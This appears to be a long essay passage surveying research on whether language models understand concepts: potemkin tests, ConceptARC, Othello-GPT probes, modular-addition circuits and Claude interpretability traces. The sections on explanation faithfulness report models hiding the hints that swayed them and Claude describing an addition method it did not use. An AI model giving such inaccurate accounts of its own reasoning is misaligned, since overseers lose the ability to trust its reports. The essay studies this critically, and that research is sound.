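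The orbital study included a small test of three large models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and the size of the force at ten points, and had to fill in the force at the other 440. The researchers didn't say that the numbers were forces. All three models must have met Newton's law many times in their training text, and anyone who tried an inverse-square rule could have calculated the missing values from a single known one. Most of the answers were poor. The models presumably had the rule but didn't recognise that it applied to the problem, a failure of transfer that is also familiar in people.

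But these models are old by the field's standards, and the test covered only five solar systems. There is also reason to expect large models to differ from small ones. A model that only predicts orbits gains little from Newton's laws, whereas one trained on text about tides, satellites, bridges and billiards could describe its data much more compactly by using the same few laws for all of them. This argument, again from L(M) + L(D|M), depends more on the breadth of the data than on the size of the model. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller taxi model trained on random walks succeeded in 77.5% of detour tests, against 63.1% for a larger one, while even a large model trained on near-shortest paths almost always failed.

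Large models are harder to study, however, because the breadth of their training data makes it harder to rule out that the data included the test task. Researchers know exactly what the small models were trained on, so they can be sure that a new task is new. The results from small models therefore show that a model can predict almost perfectly and still fail on a closely related task, but they don't show how often this happens in a model trained on most of the internet.

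The inductive bias probe could help answer that, but it requires repeatedly fine-tuning a model on made-up tasks. Vafa and colleagues couldn't do this with o3 and the others because the companies that own these models don't release them, and the full procedure is expensive. The companies could run the probe themselves.

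## Whether a correct explanation shows understanding

Outsiders can't retrain a company's private model, but they can ask it to explain its answers. Suppose a chatbot says that nine justices exchange 36 handshakes, and adds that n people exchange n(n − 1)/2 because every pair shakes hands once. This explanation is correct, but the chatbot may not be able to apply it. One could test this by asking how many handshakes twelve guests exchange if two of them refuse to shake hands with each other. The answer is 65, one fewer than the formula gives. The explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't state what actually led the chatbot to its answer. The chatbot might have remembered the number 36 from its training text and added the formula afterwards.

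Teachers ask pupils to explain their answers because a pupil who can explain a method can usually apply it too, and has usually just used it to get the answer. A language model can explain a method correctly without being able to apply it, or without having used it to get its answer, so a good explanation from a model may be weaker evidence of understanding than the same words from a pupil.

### Questions that only someone who understands can answer

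An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so an examiner needs only a few questions to detect the mistake.

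The paper turns this into a definition. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as every poem someone might call a haiku. An interpretation f assigns 1 to each text that it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might actually hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set S of texts for which the following is true:

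if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, a person who judges every text in the keystone correctly must have the right interpretation of the concept.

Suppose people hold only three views of haikus: that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, that they have 5, 8 and 5, or that any three-line poem will do. An examiner can test them with one poem about a pond, with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. Only people with the correct view will reject it, so this one poem is a keystone. But a machine might have learned a fourth rule, which requires 5, 7 and 5 syllables in poems about nature and accepts any three lines about anything else. It would reject the pond poem and pass the exam, but accept almost any three lines about trains. The ten handshake totals have the same limitation, since they identify n(n − 1)/2 only if we have already ruled out the longer formulas.

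Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding if it passes a keystone without having the right interpretation. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish that any particular set of questions is a keystone for people. The experiments mostly use a single question, which asks for a definition of the concept. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions without understanding them. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The researchers partly concede this, saying that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until they have applied it a few times. They therefore also required models to classify some examples correctly in order to pass, but this only modestly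 improved the models' results on ten further questions.

### What the failure rates mean

The study covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each defined every concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to say whether examples fitted the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

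| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The 0.55 in the first row is double the actual error rate, so it doesn't mean that the models misclassified most examples. The researchers doubled the rate so that 1 would mean chance, since someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. The LessWrong post criticizes the doubling but halves all three rates, although the researchers doubled only the first.

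In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then acknowledges that it doesn't rhyme. The researchers say that no human would give this combination of answers. But they didn't give the tasks to any people, and a selection of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make is a poor substitute for doing so. The LessWrong post includes a guess that people would fail less often than the models, which seems likely, but nobody knows by how much.

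The results also vary by subject. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples and 41% of the examples of psychological biases. The bias examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer. One question is whether a 19-year-old who worries about his secretive girlfriend overestimates how much other people notice him, and reasonable readers could disagree about the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 31% of the bias questions wrong, yet the experts accepted every example of a bias it wrote and every edit it made. This suggests that the Reddit questions were hard or had doubtful answers, not that Claude didn't know what the biases were.

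In game theory, models had more trouble generating examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time, though it classified 82% of the examples correctly. Some prompts asked for a table of nine outcomes with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A model could easily know what Pareto optimality is and still get such a table wrong. So the study is good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether it could use the concept, but weaker evidence that the models misunderstood concepts in ways no human would.

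A further test needed no outside labels. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o's second answer contradicted its first 32% of the time. The rate was about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

But when the models wrote and answered questions related to ones they had got right on MMLU, and then graded answers to them, o3-mini's grade differed from the expected one about a third of the time. It isn't always clear which step went wrong. In the paper's example, a model says that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. The answer is right, since the two people share great-great-grandparents, but the model then disagrees with it.

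### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

Nobody seems to have repeated the potemkin tests on the leading models of late 2026. Researchers have found related gaps in models from earlier that year, though these gaps are easier to explain without assuming that the model lacks the concept.

An AI can have the right rule and the right numbers and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The clearest case is a poker hand in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026). The AI player restated a rule that compares its equity, roughly its chance of winning, with its pot odds, the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in. It should fold if its equity is below the pot odds, raise if its equity is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. The pot odds were 0.167, so the player should have raised with any equity above 0.217. Its equity was 0.42, but it didn't raise, on the grounds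 that its hand had only "marginal strength".

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 cases in which two reasoning models both accepted a falsified definition that at least one simpler model rejected. One definition stated that a standby element takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary element. The reasoning models apparently supplied the missing words. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 restated the missing part in its reasoning and still accepted the definition. A charitable human reader might do the same, so these errors may reflect how strictly the models read more than what they understand.

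Psychologists distinguish performance, the score one observes, from competence, the underlying ability that the test is meant to reveal. Someone who knows how to do long multiplication will probably make a mistake if they multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, but giving them a pencil can reveal their competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same thing in language models as a "knowing-doing gap". A model writes out a correct algorithm and then makes mistakes when it follows the steps itself. Having an ordinary program run the algorithm avoids these mistakes, which suggests that the model knew the method but couldn't keep track of the intermediate results.

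Other failures seem to come from habit. *BrainBench* (2026) includes brainteasers about errands such as going to a nearby car wash. Models tend to recommend walking, because that is usually good advice for short distances, even though they have the information that the car has to be there. They averaged 40% on questions of this kind. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes a question that confuses quenching with tempering, a different heat treatment for metal. The model ignored the mistake and answered the rest. The paper attributes about 12% of such failures to a preference for giving a helpful answer even when the model has recognised that the question is faulty.

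If a model ignores a false premise because of a strong tendency to help, asking it to check the premise first may be enough to fix the problem. Other failures are harder to excuse. A person who knew that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but still recommended walking there, would show that they hadn't connected two things they knew. Philosophers usually take understanding to be the grasping of connections.

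The gap can also narrow as models improve. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on judging in one set of tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower on listing, but Claude scored only 0.08 lower. Both still had a large gap when the task involved code. People also find it harder to list every acceptable answer than to judge one, so this finding is at most loosely related to the potemkin result.

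### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also give a correct answer with a poor explanation. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles in the ARC format of coloured grids that test 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside". They asked three reasoning models from 2025 for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the finished grid. Nearly all tests of this kind give models the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. In that format, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people, who saw pictures.

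The team then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fitted all the worked examples but relied on something else, and an incorrect rule didn't fit the examples. The table covers only puzzles where the final grid was right. "With tools" means the model could write and run short Python programs.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
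|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3 with tools | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with tools | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

These shares reverse the ranking of o3 and people. In the first row, o3 got the right grid and gave the intended rule on about 53% of all the puzzles (77.1% × 68.4%). People did both on at least 54%, and on as many as 68% if all their unclear or missing rules were really the intended ones.

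The comparison is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were left unclassified. If all of those rules relied on shortcuts, people would have had about the same share of unintended rules as o3. That is unlikely, since only 3.9% of the people's classifiable rules were unintended. The people also saw colours where the models saw digits, and might have used numerical shortcuts themselves if they had seen digits. Beger and colleagues accept this and say that nobody has tested it, but they point out that other researchers have taken high scores with the same digit inputs as proof of humanlike abstraction.

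Sorting the rules into categories also takes judgement. When four team members independently sorted the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average. Each model also attempted 48 puzzles three times, and its three rules for a puzzle all fell into the same category only about 55% of the time.

### Is an unintended rule a misunderstanding?

In one of the puzzles, the right answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the values that appear least often. When the input is 3 5 8, each digit appears once, so the rule correctly gives 5. But if the input is 5 3 8, the rule still gives 5, although the right answer is now 3.

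Claude had arguably just found a different pattern. Its rule fitted every example it had seen, and nothing in them indicated that the digits were arbitrary labels for colours. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules wrong, and they acknowledge that people sometimes want AI to find patterns that humans would miss, for example in protein sequences. Block's warning about Martians also applies, since a rule isn't unintelligent just because a human wouldn't have chosen it.

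But o3 got the right grid more often when it gave the intended rule. The paper also classifies the rules o3 gave when its grid was wrong, so we can calculate how often each kind of rule led to the right grid. In the 77.1% setting, o3 gave the intended rule on about 262 puzzles and got 253 of them right, or 97%. It gave an unintended rule on about 136 puzzles and got 83 right, or 61%. The unintended rules fitted all the worked examples but often failed on the next grid. This is a serious weakness when the test is to find the rule, although some of the unintended rules that led to the right grid may be as good as the intended ones.

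Another way to tell a harmless difference from a misunderstanding is to change something that shouldn't matter. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?, which doesn't change the structure of any puzzle. On the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They suggest that the model had become too reliant on the usual digits, perhaps by training on ARC puzzles. It may also just be worse at reading grids of punctuation marks. Newer models score over 98% on ARC-AGI-1 with the usual digits, and the same swap would be an easy way to test them.

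An unintended rule therefore seems to show a failure of understanding if it depends on something irrelevant to the problem. Otherwise, it seems only to differ from the rule people would use. Claude's rule about the second-smallest digit depends on how somebody numbered the colours. A machine that found the middle by removing one cell from each end until one remained would also have an unusual rule, but it would be right about 5 3 8 and any other row with an odd number of cells.

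### Right rules and wrong grids

The models were much less accurate when they received the puzzles as pictures. o3 got 5.6% of the grids right without tools, and 29.2% when it could use tools to analyse the image with a program.

On the picture puzzles, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. With tools, o3 gave the rule 40.0% of the time and the correct grid 29.2% of the time. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 23.5% and 5.8%. Many of the errors came from misreading the picture. The models got the size of the grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or confused the colours, and o3 made at least one such mistake on about half of the puzzles. A person with blurred vision might make similar mistakes and still understand "inside" and "outside".

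The rules the models stated showed that accuracy had overstated their competence on text and understated it on pictures. Strict scoring can hide competence even on text. Claude Sonnet 4's score without tools rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

A right rule with a wrong grid fits the pattern that Mancoridis and colleagues call a potemkin, but here there is independent evidence about why the models failed, which the potemkin study lacks. When o3 and Gemini received the puzzles as text and stated the intended rule, they got the grid right about 95% of the time, so most of their trouble with pictures was presumably in seeing the grid. Claude did so only about 77% of the time, so it may also have had some trouble applying its rules.

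### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

All this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid, and more than 90% of every model's rules did. But a rule can match an answer without having produced it. For example, the chatbot that had memorized the number 36 could still correctly state that the formula gives 36.

Researchers often test whether a model's explanations are faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

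Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Young reports that a 2025 Anthropic study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The newer DeepSeek model may well be more faithful, but the two studies may not have counted acknowledgements in the same way. This matters because Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

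Whether an explanation mentions a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in which the model's explanations mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A user who read only the explanations would therefore be misled about how often the model relied on outside help.

The models also mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning text than in their final answers (about 87.5% compared with 28.6%). Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence of hints and systematically suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements. Even the reasoning text may not show how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions research on models'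 internal activity, which found that some models settle on an answer early and then continue writing out reasoning.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and reports that models' explanations of their own answers do help. Helping an observer predict is useful, but it is a weaker standard than stating the real cause. Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants because of their postcodes, but its explanation gives their low incomes as the reason. If people in those postcodes tend to have low incomes, the false explanation will still help an observer predict the next rejection.

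Researchers usually settle for a test of this kind because they don't know the real cause of a model's behaviour. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) also acknowledges this, and judges explanations by whether they are consistent with the model's behaviour. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, avoided the problem by creating the cause. He altered the internal activity of eight fairly small models on some runs, left it alone on others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. The models' reports distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing.

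The information was available inside the models. In the two models Ferrara tested for this, a simple classifier identified the altered runs from their internal activity with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but stated lower confidence in it when something had. After training for the task, a model could report the changes almost perfectly. Larger models may already have some of this ability. Ferrara describes earlier work in which a large model sometimes detected that researchers had inserted a concept into its internal activity, and occasionally identified the concept.

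A model may understand a subject even if its explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a few examples and then write a proof that leaves out how she found it. The proof is still good evidence that she understands the theorem, because she had to construct it. But we can't infer from it how she will make her next guess. In the same way, a model's correct explanation of pneumonia doesn't show that it based its diagnosis on the lungs rather than on a mark in the corner of the scan.

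### People who can't explain what they do

People's accounts of their own thinking aren't very reliable either. Ferrara mentions research showing that people give plausible but invented explanations of their mental processes, and can fail to notice when someone swaps the outcome of a choice they made. If understanding required faithful reports of one's own reasoning, many people wouldn't count as understanding subjects they know well.

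Skilled people often can't give any explanation of what they do. English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and not "an old little lovely house", but few of them could state the rule for ordering adjectives. A foreign student might know the rule and still hesitate over the sentence. It would be odd to conclude that the student understands English better. Philosophers call this kind of skill tacit, and chicken-sexers have it too. The people who solved the ConceptARC puzzles may also have relied on tacit skill. The researchers had no rule they could classify for nearly a fifth of these people's correct grids. Some of them probably hadn't bothered to write a clear rule, but others may have seen what to do without being able to put it into words.

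Tacit skill, the ability to do something without being able to explain it, is a good reason not to make explanation a condition of understanding. An image classifier that can't produce a sentence might still understand something about lungs, on either an ability-based or a model-based account. But this argument doesn't show that a model understands a rule it can state but can't apply, as in the potemkin results. A student who could define a haiku but couldn't recognise one would have learned little beyond the definition.

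A chicken-sexer's skill is also easier to trust than a silent classifier's, because the chicks are all much alike and anyone can check the results when the birds grow up. A classifier moved to a new hospital may meet conditions in which nobody has checked it. An explanation would then help, because it implies predictions about untried cases. If a model's explanation is that it picks the colour in the middle, someone can test it on 5 3 8. An answer of 3 supports the explanation, and an answer of 5 suggests that the model followed a different rule from the one it gave.

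## What a system's internal workings can show

Researchers can record every number a model calculates on the way to an answer, so they don't have to rely on the model's own explanation of how it got there. A neural network works in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Finding out what the activations represent is harder. On a model-based account of understanding, what they represent bears directly on whether the system understands. Knowing this could also help predict how the system will behave in untested situations.

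### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small, separate model that predicts some fact about the input from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a lung classifier's activations reveal that a patient has a pacemaker. They run the classifier on thousands of labelled scans, record the activations at one layer as a list x, and train a list of weights w and a number b so that

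w · x + b

is positive for patients with a pacemaker and negative for the rest. (The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.) If the probe is right about new scans, the activations contain the information.

A high probe score is less impressive if the information was easy to get anyway. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best possible from all of it:

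(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's examples is a transformer that combines the results of several studies and has to infer how much the studies really differ. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the network's representation was about as good as before. The new data contained less information, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. Subtracting the floor from both the score and the ceiling, then dividing the first result by the second, gives a corrected score of 0.63/0.81, or 0.78, before the change and 0.31/0.38, or 0.82, after it.

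Even a perfectly accurate probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The activations may contain traces of the pacemaker just because it was in the scan, without those traces affecting the diagnosis. To find out, researchers need to intervene. They keep the scan the same, change the activations to what they would have been without a pacemaker, and see whether the diagnosis changes as they predicted. The prediction matters because almost any damage to a network will change its output somehow.

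### A board inside a model that saw only moves

The best-known use of both methods involves the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so knowing who placed a disc isn't enough to tell its current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the training data included neither the rules nor a view of the board. The model's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained another version without any games that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. On games it could not have memorised, this version's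 error rate was still only 0.02%.

They next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only a weighted sum like the one above, were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A more flexible probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the worry that such a probe might have computed the board itself from traces of the moves. That was never very likely, because the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, whose activations also contain those traces.

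Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled the matter by labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so the relevant fact is which discs belong to the player about to move. With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

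The interventions are better evidence of understanding than the probes. Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Its original predictions, compared with the same altered boards, averaged 2.68 errors. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors, against 2.59), so the model can't have been recalling similar positions from its training.

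*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier findings as showing that the model first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves, though this order often doesn't hold late in a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the model often identified the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board became fully correct. With few empty squares left, it may have had simpler ways to find a legal move.

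*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes later evidence about Othello-GPT, including results from the inductive bias probe, as more pessimistic, especially about boards with the same legal moves. The later results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a model can keep a record of the board without using all of it when it learns something new.

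The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work as support for the view that language models build world models, and cautiously linked this to understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the model acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but says that calling this a world model doesn't establish anything further. That seems right. On a model-based account, Othello-GPT understands which moves are legal about as well as anything could, but the result doesn't show whether it could work out the rules of another game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board representations in seven language models they trained on the game, so the finding isn't limited to one network.

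### A network that adds by turning a wheel

Researchers have worked out more or less the whole method that one small network uses to add numbers. Beckmann and Queloz use this network as their main example of a machine grasping a principle. Neel Nanda and others trained it, a transformer with a single layer, to add modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 after 112. So 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The training data included the answers to only some of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums.

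The network turns each number into an angle. If a full circle is 113 steps, 55 is a turn of 55 steps, and adding 71 means turning 71 steps further. After 126 steps the pointer has gone round once and stopped at 13, so the network never has to subtract 113. It combines the two turns with the school formula for adding angles,

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and its counterpart for sines. Then it gives every possible answer c a score:

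cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k is how fast the circle turns. The right answer always scores 1, but when k = 1, 12 scores almost as much as 13. A faster circle separates neighbours better but can give high scores to numbers far away. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles. The table shows this with three circles, whose speeds are chosen for illustration.

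| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.61 | 1.38 |
| 69 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The researchers confirmed this by disabling the parts that do the turning at various points in training and, in a separate test, disabling everything else. They found that the network first memorised the sums in its training data, then gradually built the turning method while its score on new sums stayed low. The score jumped to nearly 100% only when the memorised answers faded, after about 10,000 passes through the data. For much of the time that the new method was developing, it therefore had no visible effect on the score, and researchers could detect it only by examining the network's internals.

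A critic could compare the network to the man who has memorised Levesque's Book B, since the network follows a procedure that works for every sum without knowing what addition is for. Beckmann and Queloz would answer that it has replaced thousands of separate facts with the principle that connects them. They would count this as a kind of understanding, though one limited to a single operation.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

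Large models are much harder to analyze, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers particular prompts. To add 36 and 59, it used several mechanisms at once. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one estimated the total at around 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and a third computed its last two digits, 95. The first two results are nearly enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

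When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This is a correct way to add, but it isn't the method the model used. The explanation presumably came from the many descriptions of addition in the model's training text, whereas the method it used developed because it gave right answers. A probe or a trace can therefore reveal a false explanation that checking the sum would not.

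Concluding that the model doesn't understand addition would be harsh, since many adults would add 36 and 60, take away 1, and still teach a child to carry. Working out the last digit separately from the rough size of the answer is also a real method, and Beckmann and Queloz point out that it somewhat resembles carrying. The better reason for doubt is that the answer depends on several partial methods agreeing, and one trace doesn't show how they would behave on much longer numbers.

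### Beckmann and Queloz's three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these by what the model connects. They use "conceptual understanding" for connecting different appearances of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a pattern of activity, or feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature therefore affected what the model wrote.

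State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, for instance that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can track facts that change, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, as in the network that adds by rotation. These levels make the question more precise, because a model might have the concept of a planet and represent every planet's position without having anything like Newton's laws.

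One might object that a pattern of activity can correlate with a bridge without being about it. Beckmann and Queloz reply by drawing on philosophers who hold that training gives a feature a function, much as natural selection gave the heart one. If the feature's function is to represent the bridge, its activity when Claude describes its own body counts as an error. This reply probably won't satisfy Searle, but it will satisfy people who think the right history can give a system's states their meaning.

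Beckmann and Queloz say that language models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from good general methods to memorised answers and shortcuts, which run side by side with little central control. On their account, finding a good mechanism shows that the model has some understanding, but not that it will use that mechanism to answer the next question.

### All ten grids right

A test can look for signs of this mixture by asking a model to apply the same rule many times. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) does this with ConceptARC-100, a new set of 1,600 puzzles in the ARC format, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids, about three times as many as in the original. The researchers tested models with publicly available weights, not the leading private ones.

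The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. If its errors had been independent, with a 63.5% chance of success on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.011) and almost never failed all ten. It actually failed all ten in 6.8% of the puzzles, or about 109 of them.

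So the errors were concentrated in particular puzzles. Qwen's average ranged from 33% on counting to 83% on finding a centre, but allowing for these differences between concepts raises the expected figure only to about 4%. The most likely explanation is that success depended heavily on whether the model had found a good rule for that puzzle. But if it had always found either the right rule or nothing useful, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles and none in the rest. Instead, it solved some but not all of the grids in 70% of the puzzles.

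Some of these mixed results must come from partial rules, which work on only some grids. Others could be slips, since a model with the right rule that miscopied one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time. An experiment with a small network, VARC, suggests that partial rules are a large part of the problem, at least for that network. VARC was trained only on these puzzles, with three examples of each puzzle for one version and 24 for another.

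| Model | Grids right | All ten right | All ten expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5% | 23.2% | 1.1% |
| VARC, 3 examples per puzzle | 17.6% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| VARC, 24 examples per puzzle | 77.4% | 58.3% | 7.7% |

With more examples to rule out wrong patterns, VARC solved more than half of the puzzles completely.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared Qwen's internal activations for pairs of puzzles. They measured how often two puzzles with the same type of transformation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar activations than two with different types. Chance would be 50%. The figure reached 73.4% in the middle layers, compared with 64.5% for puzzles that shared a concept such as "inside and outside". The figure for transformations was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked similar, so appearance alone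 didn't explain the grouping.

This shows that the model had sorted the puzzles sensibly, but not that the sorting helped to solve them. The researchers say the link to behaviour is only correlational, and they suggest interventions as the next step. VARC's results are a reason for caution, because it got fewer than one grid in five right even though its representations were grouped by transformation 86.2% of the time. Classifying a puzzle as one that involves recolouring does not identify which objects to recolour.

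### Two skulls with the same pixels

A model can also give perfect answers when its internal workings are badly organised. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw pictures of a skull that look identical. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input it will get. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other in the ordinary way to copy the Picbreeder image.

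Every part of these networks responds to each pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, the parts are mostly symmetrical, and separate ones correspond to the eyes, the mouth and the overall shape. The trained network is a jumble of irregular patterns that become symmetrical only in the final layer. When the researchers varied a single weight, the mouth opened or an eye winked in the Picbreeder network, while the skull smeared in the trained one. They call the jumbled kind of structure a fractured entangled representation, because it splits one idea into disconnected pieces and mixes up ideas that should be separate.

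The skull is a harder case for an accuracy test than the handshake table, which would fail if a tenth justice joined the court. A wider test wouldn't help with the skull because the test already covers every pixel. Someone who only wants the picture can reasonably say the difference doesn't matter. Kumar and colleagues reply that it matters for what the network could learn next, since a network that represents symmetry once could use it to draw other faces. The results of varying the weights support this only indirectly.

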